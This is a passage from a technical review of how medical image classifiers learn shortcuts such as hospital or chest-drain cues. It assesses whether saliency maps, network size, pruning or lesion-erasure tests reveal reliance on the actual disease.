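They used an 18-layer ResNet and created two medical tasks, each with a built-in shortcut. In the first, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart on X-rays from two hospitals. During training, 90% of the diseased patients came from one hospital, and in the test 90% came from the other. In the second, it had to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. This relationship was also reversed in the test.

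They compared ordinary training with five alternatives that all used a mask marking the relevant region. For pneumonia, the masks came from boxes that experts had drawn. For the heart, the mask was just a circle that excluded the edges of the image.

- **Scrambled surroundings:** the network trains on images in which the pixels outside the region are in random order.
- **ActDiff:** the network sees the full image, with a penalty if its internal response differs from its response to the scrambled version.
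- **Adversarial:** a second network tries to tell those two responses apart, and the first learns to prevent it.
- **GradMask and RRR:** two penalties on the gradient outside the region, so they act on the saliency map itself.

The table gives the AUC under the reversed shortcut and the overlap between the region and the Integrated Gradients map, both averaged over ten training runs. Viviano and colleagues turned each map into an outline by keeping its highest-scoring pixels, with the number kept equal to the number of pixels in the region.

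| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scrambled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The ordinary pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.20, far worse than guessing, because the shortcut's correlation with pneumonia was reversed in the test. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, the largest improvement on either medical task, but the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask, which acted on the map directly, raised the overlap to 0.08, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than chance.

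The results for the heart were closer to those expected, since ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the map. But scrambling the surroundings gave the highest AUC, even though it improved the Integrated Gradients map only slightly and made the gradient and occlusion maps slightly worse.

The map could also change with little improvement in classification. When the researchers removed the link between hospital and disease, GradMask raised the overlap for the heart from 0.42 to 0.48, but the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94. This kind of training can also worsen classification when there is no shortcut to remove, as when ActDiff lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.60.

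Viviano and colleagues did find the expected relationship in artificial images, where the network had to count crosses and the shortcut was a box in one corner. Training that moved the saliency map away from the box also improved test performance. In those images, the shortcut and the evidence were in separate places. But the direction of an X-ray changes how the lungs themselves look, so the map can stay inside the area the expert marked while the network still uses the shortcut.

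The pneumonia overlaps are so low that the maps may have been close to random. If the boxes covered a tenth of the image, a random map covering the same area would have an overlap of about 0.05. Viviano and colleagues also didn't measure reliance by altering the lesion, so ActDiff could have made the network rely more on the pneumonia without the map showing it. They caution that their datasets were small and the shifts extreme. But whether the maps or the theory were wrong, someone choosing a pneumonia network by its Integrated Gradients map would have passed over the best one.

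Reducing a network's use of a shortcut may not be enough either. In *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-Ray Classification Under Distribution Shift*, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied five existing methods to chest X-ray networks that might use demographic information as a shortcut. The methods could narrow performance gaps between patient groups on the original data, but the improvement often did not carry over to five other hospitals.

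### Was it the map or the new training images?

Saliency maps appear to have helped a network grade pressure ulcers in Choi, Rhee and colleagues (2025), *Improving Clinical Generalization of Pressure Ulcer Stage Classification Through Saliency-Guided Data Augmentation*. The network, trained to grade photographs of these wounds from stage 1 to stage 4, was 75% accurate on 38 new hospital photographs. The researchers then made 296 extra training images by painting white specks and lines around wounds to imitate ointment, gauze and tape, using the maps to avoid covering the areas that seemed to determine the stage. After further training, accuracy on the same 38 photographs was 89%.

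With so few photographs, the gain is only five or six more correct answers. The reported 75% is slightly odd, since 28 correct out of 38 would be 74% and 29 would be 76%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their data came from a single institution, so the result gives little idea of how the network would perform at another hospital.

The study can't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the altered images. The second network had seen realistic clutter that the first had not, and it had trained for another 100 passes through the data. To isolate the maps' effect, the researchers would have needed a third network with the same amount of extra training and the same painted marks, but placed without using the heat maps. The new images seem a more likely explanation. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*,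 Janizek said that changing and improving the data had a very sizable impact in his own work.

Choi and colleagues also made their heat maps in an unusual way, by averaging all the feature maps of one late layer without using gradients or a class score. The maps show where that layer responded strongly, but not whether the response affected the predicted stage.

Choi and colleagues show four misclassified photographs in which the first network's maps already highlighted the wound, even though the network predicted the wrong stage. After the extra training, the maps spread over a wider area, including white parts of the image, and they took this as a sign that the network was now using broader cues. Rodriguez and colleagues had treated spread-out maps as a sign that a network had learned the wrong features.

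## Do smaller networks rely less on irrelevant cues in other studies?

Rodriguez and colleagues compared one plain network with four ResNets, which is a narrow basis for a claim about simpler networks in general. Studies that scored saliency maps across network sizes found no consistent advantage for small networks. Experiments that measure accuracy on images where a shortcut gives the wrong answer are more informative. They suggest that a small network can rely less on a shortcut than a large one, but mainly when training gives extra weight to such images and the network is too small to memorise them.

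### Maps that researchers judged by eye

In *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, Kumar (2025) trained very small networks, each with one hidden layer of 2 to 64 units, to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, such as 4 and 9. The saliency maps came from a 24-unit network. For a correctly classified 4, the map highlighted the stem and the crossbar, and it looked much the same after Kumar pruned the network by deleting the smallest 95% of its weights. Kumar concluded that the pruned network keeps the reasoning of the original.

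There is no map from a larger network to compare these maps with, and none of them has a score. Where Kumar did compare network sizes, the larger network did better. The 64-unit network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.862 when a random 7 × 7 patch of each image was blanked out, compared with 0.847 for the 24-unit network. The larger network also did better with random noise at every level tested. Random noise is much less damaging than an attack designed to cause errors, so this doesn't contradict the accuracy results of Rodriguez and colleagues.

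*Efficient Deep Network Architectures for Fast Chest X-Ray Tuberculosis Screening and Visualization* (Pasa, Golkov and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with about 230,000 parameters, a thirtieth as many as the next smallest network considered. It was compared with larger networks only through published accuracy figures, which came from similar but not always identical data. A radiologist among the authors examined the small network's maps and found that they marked visible tuberculosis in many cases. The maps also highlighted the edges of the organs in the middle of the chest, whether or not the patient was ill.

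Pasa and colleagues got their most striking result by training the same architecture on three collections of X-rays instead of one. The map for one patient became much less noisy and concentrated on the diseased area, an improvement that came from the added data rather than the network's size. But all 304 patients in one of the added collections, from Belarus, had tuberculosis. Any peculiarity of the Belarus images would therefore predict the disease, much as in the COVID-19 datasets, and a better map of a patient from elsewhere can't rule out that the network used it.

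A third study, *A Knowledge Distillation-Based Approach to Enhance Transparency of Classifier Models* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), did show maps from both a large network and a small one. It used distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". The teacher was a DenseNet-121 and the student had five convolutional layers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the teacher and the best student on each dataset.

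| Dataset | Teacher | Best student |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours (MRI) | 98.77 | 97.48 |
| Eye disease (retinal photographs) | 98.37 | 93.51 |
| Alzheimer's disease (MRI) | 99.38 | 99.46 |

The student clearly matched the teacher only on Alzheimer's disease. (For brain tumours, the paper's text gives the teacher's accuracy as 96.76%, which would put the student ahead.) Even the Alzheimer's result is doubtful, because the dataset included altered copies of scans and Jiang and colleagues divided the images at random, so the training and test sets may overlap.

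The researchers judged by eye where the maps fell, using one image per class. They also reported a "fidelity score", the network's confidence in a class after an adversarial change to the image divided by its confidence before. That score doesn't compare the map with the lesion. The student's main map is also an average of a layer's feature maps, so it has the same weakness as the pressure-ulcer maps of Choi and colleagues. The study is good evidence that a five-layer network can be accurate and quick to analyse, but it gives little reason to think the student relied more on the disease than its teacher did.

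### Maps that researchers scored

#### Compressing a network

In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how Grad-CAM maps change when a network is made smaller. They trained VGG16, a network without bypass connections, on everyday photographs with outlined objects, and made smaller versions of it by pruning and distillation. To keep the comparison fair, they scored each network only on the photographs it classified correctly.

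In the table, classification is mean average precision, a standard score for images that can contain several objects. Localisation is the AUC for separating pixels inside the object from those outside it, and hits are from the pointing game. All three are percentages.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Classification | Localisation | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.22 | 91.83 | 88.79 | 80.21 |
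| Individual weights pruned | 0.53 | 87.42 | 84.13 | 75.43 |
| Whole filters pruned | 3.27 | 83.76 | 79.98 | 75.29 |
| Distilled | 0.29 | 76.91 | 78.74 | 67.26 |
| Distilled, with training to copy the original's maps | 0.29 | 80.86 | 88.06 | 79.12 |

The smaller networks' maps fell on the object less often. Park and colleagues argue that a network with less capacity has to abandon its normal way of deciding and use shortcuts. Rodriguez and colleagues argue almost the opposite from their own maps. Neither group tested its explanation by changing the supposed shortcut and measuring the effect on the network's output.

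The smaller networks were also less accurate, which may account for part of the difference. In a further experiment on ImageNet, accuracy was nearly equal (73.37% and 73.31%), but the localisation score still fell from 81.64 to 76.01. Pretraining complicates the distillation results, because the original network started from ImageNet weights and the distilled ones from random weights.

The last row of the table shows that a network with 0.29 million parameters can produce well-placed maps. The ordinary distilled network's poor maps were therefore due at least partly to its training. The improved maps are weak evidence about what the network relies on, because it was trained directly to produce well-placed maps.

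#### Light and heavy pruning

More recently, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) found that pruning can make maps tidier. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, they pruned an 18-layer ResNet that recognises ten classes of everyday photograph. After each round of pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained the network. Accuracy was 84.2% for the full network and stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% as they removed up to 70% of the weights, so the networks they compared were almost equally accurate.

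The Gini coefficient measured how concentrated each map was. It is 0 if every pixel has the same score and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of it. Gradient maps were most concentrated with about 10% of the weights pruned, and Integrated Gradients maps with about 20%. On the ROAD test of faithfulness, gradient maps did best at about 20% pruning, while Integrated Gradients improved only beyond 30% and did best at 50% to 70%. The ROAD scores are hard to interpret without matching scores for pixels removed in random order.

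Suwal and colleagues also examined what the network had learned about parachutes by grouping patches that produced similar internal responses. At 30% pruning and above, they found more unrelated textures among the important groups and greater reliance on the background. Yet at 30%, the saliency maps looked sharper and more focused on the object. This was a single class judged by eye, but it is a direct reason not to treat a sharper map as a sign that the network ignores the background.

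Results from other pruning studies are similarly mixed. Suwal and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which moderate pruning made Grad-CAM maps less noisy, and a 2024 study in which pruning without retraining could ruin the explanations while the predictions stayed stable. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) found that pruning a ResNet-50 did not reduce its interpretability until it also reduced accuracy. That study examined whether parts of the network responded to concepts that people recognise, and did not use saliency maps.

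Pruning can remove background highlights from the saliency map of a single image. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) removed the neurons that mattered least for one input. Before pruning, the gradient highlighted many background areas that mattered little to the output, and moderate pruning left the more important features highlighted. In this case, the background highlights were not evidence that the full network depended on the background.

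#### Eleven networks on the same X-rays

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) is the most useful comparison of saliency maps across network sizes. Cedro and Chlebus trained 11 networks three times each on two chest X-ray collections and one of pets, made maps with five methods, and compared the maps with outlines of the disease or animal. For an outline of 1,000 pixels, their main score is the share of the map's 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that fall inside it. A random map would on average score the share of the image that the outline covers, about 18% for COVID-19 and 1.4% for pneumothorax.

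The table shows results for the seven networks trained from random weights. The map scores are in per cent.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | COVID-19: AUC | COVID-19: gradient map | COVID-19: Grad-CAM | Pneumothorax: AUC | Pneumothorax: gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.99 | 28.3 | 25.8 | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 0.99 | 29.0 | 21.9 | 0.86 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 0.99 | 28.8 | 22.9 | 0.77 | 2.0 |
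| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 1.00 | 28.6 | 25.3 | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 1.00 | 28.3 | 22.1 | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| DenseNet-169 | 12.5 | 1.00 | 29.6 | 28.5 | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 0.99 | 26.5 | 32.3 | 0.87 | 2.8 |

Among the ResNets, the gradient maps for COVID-19 score almost the same at every size. Among the DenseNets, Grad-CAM scores improve steadily with size, but the gradient map scores worst for the largest network. Whether larger DenseNets appear to focus more or less on the disease may therefore depend on which method is used. On pneumothorax, smaller networks score slightly better in both families, but all the scores are close to chance.

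Cedro and Chlebus conclude that larger networks do not reliably give better maps, but their results give no more support to the view that smaller networks do. Which networks count as "simpler" also depends on the measure, since DenseNet-121 has the fewest parameters in the table but more layers than any of the ResNets. The shallowest network has 18 layers, so the study doesn't cover anything as shallow as CBR-LargeT.

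Pretraining on medical images had mixed effects. On COVID-19, a DenseNet-121 scored 34.9% with Grad-CAM when pretrained on another chest X-ray collection, compared with 22.1% when trained from random weights. With a method that shuffles patches between images, pretraining lowered its score from 33.6% to 25.8%.

### Following the shortcut and memorising the exceptions

A more direct way to study shortcuts is to measure accuracy on images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) did this with two collections of photographs in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. One task was to tell blond from non-blond hair, with gender as the shortcut because few of the blond people were men. The other was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the water or land background as the shortcut.

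They divided each collection into four groups, such as blond men and blond women, and recorded the error in the group where the network did worst. Ordinary training gave poor results for that group at every network size, so they upweighted the rare groups to make all four count equally in training.

With upweighting, larger networks had lower average error but higher worst-group error. The hair-colour networks were 10-layer ResNets of different widths. The narrowest had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new images, while those wide enough to fit every training image exceeded 60%. The bird models were simpler classifiers that used features from a fixed network. Their lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with only 90 features. Among models large enough to fit every training image, the lowest was 42.4%.

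#### A worked example

Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that a large network can follow the shortcut and memorise the images where the shortcut fails. For example, a network might be trained on 1,000 X-rays, half of them showing a collapsed lung. In 950, a chest drain is present exactly when the lung has collapsed. The other 50 show either an untreated collapse with no drain or a drain with no collapse. A network that reads the lung itself might get 80% right in every group, because the signs are sometimes faint.

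A small network can't memorise many images, so it does best with the rule that has the lower training error. A large network can reach zero training error with either rule by memorising the images that rule gets wrong, and it tends to learn the rule that leaves fewer images to memorise.

| Training | Error if the network follows the drain | Error if it follows the lung | Images to memorise with the drain | Images to memorise with the lung |
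|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 20% | 50 | 200 |
| Exceptions upweighted | 50% | 20% | 50 | 200 |
| Other images cut from 950 to 50 | 50% | 20% | 50 | 20 |

With ordinary training, both networks should follow the drain. Upweighting the exceptions makes them count for half of the total, which raises the error from following the drain to 50%, so the small network switches to the lung. The large network still follows the drain, because it still has only 50 images to memorise if it does. Removing most of the ordinary images makes it switch to the lung, because following the lung then requires less memorising.

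#### The same argument for a linear classifier

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier with one feature for the true label, one for the shortcut and many features of noise. With enough noise features, each image has a nearly unique noise pattern, so the classifier can memorise an image by adding weight along that pattern, which hardly affects its predictions for other images.

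Many such classifiers fit all the training images, and training favours the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, ‖w‖². Let n be the number of training images, m the number of exceptions and σ² the size of the noise. They showed that there is a classifier using the shortcut with

‖w‖² ≤ a + bm/σ²,

while every classifier that ignores the shortcut and uses the true feature has

‖w‖² ≥ cn/σ²,

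where a, b and c are positive constants. The first limit grows with the number of exceptions and the second with the number of images, so the shortcut wins if exceptions are rare enough. Upweighting makes no difference because the favoured classifier already fits every image.

Their theorem covers an extreme case, in which at least 99.95% of the images follow the shortcut and the shortcut is much less noisy than the true feature. In this case, a classifier with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds. A classifier with no noise features cannot memorise, and its worst-group error can be below a quarter.

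#### When size stops hurting

In simulations, larger models had higher worst-group error only when most of the training data followed the shortcut and the shortcut was at least as informative as the true feature. When the researchers balanced the groups or made the shortcut uninformative, large models did best.

Cutting the data also worked on real photographs. For a hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the training images, with equal numbers in each group. A large network trained on this subset did best on the exceptions, with a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the images with upweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

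### Why ordinary training gives a different result

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied the case where nobody knows which images are the exceptions. This is usual in medicine, where a dataset may record the disease but not the drain. They trained networks in the ordinary way, without upweighting, and varied depth, width, architecture and starting weights. Their tests included the same hair and bird photographs and a collection of sentence pairs.

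Larger networks never did clearly worse on the worst group. On the birds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Larger pretrained networks also did better on the sentence pairs, but size made little difference for hair colour. For networks trained from random weights, greater size neither helped nor hurt on any task.

This is compatible with the earlier result. In the first row of the worked example, the small network already relies on the drain, so it has no advantage that a larger network would lose. Pham and colleagues also trained their networks until the networks classified nearly all the training images correctly. Even the smaller ones could therefore memorise exceptions, so the study provides little evidence about networks too small to memorise them.

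Results that did not get worse with network size could still be poor. In one experiment on the birds, the worst-group error levelled off at around 50% however many features the researchers added. They advise using larger pretrained networks when the groups are unknown, but when group labels were available, methods that used them generally gave better results.

In this study, using a larger network helped only with pretraining. This may be because a pretrained network already has features for recognising birds, so it relies less on the background. Larger networks may also have learned better features from the pretraining data. The experiments don't establish why the combination helps.

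### The easiest cue may be the shortcut

In the simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, the shortcut and the true feature were equally easy to learn apart from the noise. They acknowledge that real data may differ, because recognising the true label can require a more complex calculation and networks may tend to learn simpler ones. A small network could then be more likely to use the shortcut, because it can't learn the more complex calculation.

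On Kumar's digits, a network with 4 hidden units was nearly perfect at telling 0 from 1, but telling 4 from 9 reliably took between 12 and 24 units. A medical version of this task could use a 0 or 1 in the corner of each image to record the hospital and a 4 or 9 in the middle to represent the disease. If most patients with the disease came from one hospital, a 4-unit network could easily learn the hospital mark but not the disease, while a 24-unit network could learn either. Kumar didn't run this experiment, but it shows why shrinking a network might leave it able to learn the shortcut but not the disease.

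Whether a smaller network relies less on irrelevant cues depends on which cue is simpler, since small size does not in itself favour medically relevant ones. A chest drain is a bright tube with sharp edges, while a small collapsed lung may show only as a faint line, so the drain is probably the easier cue. A large white patch of pneumonia may be easier to recognise than the faint texture left by a scanner, and a small network might then rely less on the scanner texture.

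Limiting the kind of function a network can compute doesn't remove the problem either. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that works from 64 × 64 pixel patches of a 512 × 512 image, so it has only local information. It performed about as well as a standard network that sees the whole image. But in one X-ray that was wrongly labelled as showing a collapsed lung, the patch classifier's map traced the course of a chest tube, and three kinds of map from the standard network highlighted the tube too. The paper concludes that the model had used a shortcut. A tube is a local feature, so a network restricted to local features can still detect it.

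### What happens at other hospitals

Network size often makes little difference to performance on images from the collection used for training. *Comparing Different Deep Learning Architectures for Classification of Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports AUCs over five findings of 0.857 for an 18-layer ResNet and 0.866 for a 152-layer one, both trained on CheXpert with the same settings. It concludes that much smaller networks can match or beat deeper ones. If that also held at new hospitals, the smaller network would be the obvious choice.

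*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026) gives some evidence on this. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. In the versions used by Cedro and Chlebus, these architectures have 6.9 million and 85.5 million parameters. The table gives average AUCs, and its NIH figures cover only the findings available at each outside site.

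| Findings compared | Test images | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight shared with Stanford | NIH | 0.857 | 0.844 |
| Eight shared with Stanford | Stanford | 0.824 | 0.803 |
| Ten shared with Hanoi | NIH | 0.829 | 0.817 |
| Ten shared with Hanoi | Hanoi | 0.893 | 0.886 |

The smaller network did slightly better on every test set. Its lead grew from 0.013 to 0.021 at Stanford but shrank from 0.012 to 0.007 in Hanoi, so there is no sign that it generally transfers better to other hospitals' X-rays. Both networks scored higher on the Hanoi X-rays than on the NIH ones, probably because panels of radiologists had labelled the Hanoi X-rays, while the NIH labels came from written reports.

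Neither network was ready to use at Stanford without adjustment. With the cut-off chosen at the NIH, the DenseNet's detection rate for fluid in the lung tissue fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, and the transformer detected no cases. The DenseNet still ranked patients well for this finding, with an AUC above 0.82. This kind of problem has more to do with the cut-off than with the network's size or the image region it uses.

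The networks differed much more in their saliency maps than in their AUCs. At the NIH, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the marked finding 48.7% of the time for the DenseNet and 18.8% for the transformer. The figures were 54.1% and 36.8% at Stanford, and 32.7% and 22.4% in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM explained the transformer poorly, since it agreed little with two other methods. The DenseNet's better localisation therefore may not mean that it relied more on the disease.

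They also tested whether maps could identify individual mistakes. For each positive diagnosis, they measured how strongly the map was concentrated on the chest. At the NIH, this measure separated the DenseNet's correct diagnoses from its false alarms no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.484. In Hanoi its AUC was 0.618, lower than the 0.685 for the network's own confidence. Adding the measure to an error detector calibrated at the NIH made detection in Hanoi worse, because the relationship between concentrated maps and correct answers had reversed.

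This comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because a DenseNet and a transformer are built very differently. The Pap smear study by Karasu Benyes and colleagues, in which the smallest networks transferred worst, has a similar problem because its networks were pretrained differently. The two studies show that a small network can transfer well or badly. A fair test of size would need several sizes of one architecture, all with the same pretraining and training data.

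Changing the training method can also reduce the influence of a shortcut. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* used specialist teacher networks to guide the training of other networks on chest X-rays and skin images with planted shortcuts. On test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the disease, this method had the best overall AUC of those compared, and it matched or beat a network trained on clean data. But distillation alone does not prevent shortcut learning, because a student network will learn to rely on chest drains if it copies the outputs of a teacher that relies on them.

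### When each size has the advantage

The case for a smaller network is strongest when the developers know which patients are exceptions to the shortcut, give those patients more weight in training, and use a network that can't memorise them. It also helps if the disease is at least as easy to recognise as the shortcut. Even if a small network learns nothing better than a large one, it may be worth choosing because it is cheaper to run. Pasa and colleagues designed theirs with clinics in low-income countries in mind.

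A larger network is a better choice when the signs of disease are subtle, when good pretrained weights are available, or when the developers can balance the groups by discarding images. This may be difficult in medicine, where exceptions to the usual pattern can be very rare. With only 25 untreated patients with a collapsed lung, balancing four groups would leave just 100 X-rays.

A small network's advantage depends mainly on training that upweights exceptions to a shortcut. In the 2022 study, Rodriguez and colleagues used ordinary training for the comparison with CBR-LargeT and started from random weights. Under those conditions, network size made little difference to performance on the worst group in experiments by Pham and colleagues. If CBR-LargeT did rely less on irrelevant cues than ResNet-50, the mechanism described by Sagawa and colleagues is unlikely to be the reason.

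## How could one test whether a simpler network relies more on the disease?

One could test this directly by training networks that differ only in size, altering the lesion or some other part of the image, and comparing how much each network's score changes. Neither the 2022 study nor the later comparisons of saliency maps across network sizes did this. Researchers have tried most parts of this test separately, and each part has weaknesses that could make one network size look better than it is.

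### Setting up the comparison

1. Choose one architecture and vary only its width, the number of filters per layer. Halving the width of CBR-LargeT would cut its convolutional weights to about a quarter but leave its depth and filter size unchanged. "Simpler" meant shallower in the 2022 study, so a second series should vary depth. Extra layers of 1 × 1 filters would add depth without widening the patch of image that each value depends on.
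2. Train every size fully and compare only sizes whose AUCs on unaltered images fall within a margin chosen beforehand, such as 0.01. Stopping the better networks early would also equalise accuracy, but it would compare half-trained networks with finished ones.
3. Train about 20 copies of each size from different random seeds.
4. Rescale the scores to match each network's actual error rates, as Jaheen did.
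5. Repeat the experiment with extra weight on patients for whom the shortcut fails, since small networks had lower worst-group error mainly under that kind of training.
6. Before training, write down the hypothesis, the test images, the edits and the smallest difference that would matter.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, illustrate what can happen when test images influence development. They tried early versions of their own model on their main test and changed its training in response. The final model was right on 84.9% of the images with a lesion in that test, but on only 47.6% of those in a new set from four other sources. The new set was also harder, since three commercial models dropped too, though by less, from 86–89% to 63–74%.

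### Erasing the lesion

The most direct test of reliance resembles Jaheen's. The researcher fills in the lesion, then makes a control edit by using the same program on a region of the same shape elsewhere. The measure is

R = score after the control edit − score after erasing the lesion,

averaged over patients.

Gurram and colleagues ran a yes-or-no version of this test on vision-language models, asking whether each image showed the finding. For 219 images with a lesion, they measured how often a model denied the finding or declined to decide after the erasure, then subtracted how often it did so after the control edit. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, as does one that denies the finding whenever it detects editing.

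Nine commercial models were right on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images with a lesion. After the lesion was erased, they still reported the finding in 41.1% to 61.6% of cases. Models with similar accuracy can therefore respond quite differently to the erasure, so the comparison needs more than matched accuracy.

The main weakness of this test is that an erasure can leave some of the disease behind. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. Some of these may be reading errors, because the radiologist also reported a finding in 5 of 29 unedited images without a lesion. On the 20 erasures that the specialists accepted, the commercial models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time, so leftover disease does not explain the whole result. In a comparison of network sizes, specialists should approve the erasures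 before anyone runs the networks on them.

A network may also react to the editing itself. Gurram and colleagues trained a detector that could tell control-edited images from unedited ones with an AUC of 0.826. To check whether an early version of their own model was responding to the editing, they erased different amounts of the lesion. The model reported no lesion in 86.7% of cases when they erased all of it and in 19.6% when they erased half. When they pasted the original lesion back into the erased image, the figure was only 7.0%. The model was therefore responding mostly to the lesion.

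Even so, the final model's performance on edited images did not carry over to unedited ones. After training on erased images, it scored 0.758 on the main test, compared with the best commercial score of 0.470. Gurram and colleagues then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without, from the same video. It scored 0.243, the same as before its special training. A test of network size should therefore include unedited pairs and should not train the networks on erased images. It should also use a second way of filling in the lesion, because the choice of replacement strongly affected the results of Poolpol and colleagues.

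### Changing the background and planting a cue

If a smaller network relies more on the disease, changes elsewhere in the image should usually affect it less. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) removed everything outside the brain and found that accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. Yet simple classifiers given only the background, described by the features of networks not yet trained on these scans, were 84.1% to 88.5% accurate, when guessing would give 25%. The trained networks hardly needed this possible shortcut, but they may still have used it when it was there, because the test shows only that the brain was enough.

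Results on chest X-rays were less reassuring. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, trained networks on full X-rays and then blacked out different regions. For all five findings, the networks did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. A radiology resident shown 35 cases of disease with the lungs removed identified the disease in only 2. This is a strong hint that the networks used shortcuts, though some of the remaining evidence was legitimate, because a mask that follows the outline of the lungs leaves the heart and sometimes the fluid around the lungs visible.

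Nobody knows every shortcut in a real dataset, so the researcher should also plant one for the test. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* used noise spread over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place and a small square in a random place. In the test images, these cues were equally common in both classes. A comparison of network sizes should use all three, because a small network might ignore the noise but easily learn a square.

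The researcher can add the planted cue to a test image and remove it exactly, so it is clear what changed. The researcher can also use the cue to check the test itself. If the cue appears with the disease in every training image and neither the smaller nor the larger network responds when the cue disappears, either the networks never learned it or the measure is too insensitive to use.

### Generating the missing image

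A pacemaker or a chest drain is harder to remove convincingly than a square. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), Weng, Pegios and colleagues used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to produce counterfactual images. These show what a patient's X-ray might have looked like with or without a pacemaker.

They trained 18-layer ResNets to recognise an enlarged heart, varying how many of the diseased training patients had a pacemaker. They then added or removed the pacemaker in test images and recorded the change in the predicted probability. In the last column, a positive number means the probability fell when they removed the pacemaker.

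| Diseased training patients with a pacemaker | Average size of the change, all test images | Average change when a pacemaker disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 |

Both measures rise with the strength of the shortcut, which is good evidence that the method detects it. But at 50%, where the training data were balanced, predictions still moved by an average of 0.12. These changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so they probably came largely from the editing. A comparison of network sizes should keep the sign of each change, because otherwise a network whose output changes sharply after any edit would seem to rely heavily on the pacemaker.

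Generators can also change more than the researcher intended. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added diseases to normal chest X-rays. Two readers found 93% of the 800 edited images realistic, and for six findings they saw the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases. Adding one disease raised diagnostic networks' scores for other diseases, which Cooke and colleagues took as evidence that the networks relied on shortcuts.

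That conclusion is at best partly right for the heart. An enlarged heart also appeared, unrequested, in 35% to 50% of the images generated for most other findings, so a network that raised its score for an enlarged heart may have been correct. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that generated X-rays may contain changes too subtle for readers to see. Small and large networks might differ in their sensitivity to those changes, which would look like a difference in how much they rely on the disease.

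### Removing pixels and training again

Retraining the network on edited images is another way to deal with their strange look. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They removed the pixels that a saliency map ranked highest from every training and test image, then trained a network from scratch. If the map is good, removing those pixels should lower the retrained network's accuracy more than removing pixels at random does.

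The random baseline shows why retraining was necessary. A ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images. By this test, gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that combine several noisy maps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better.

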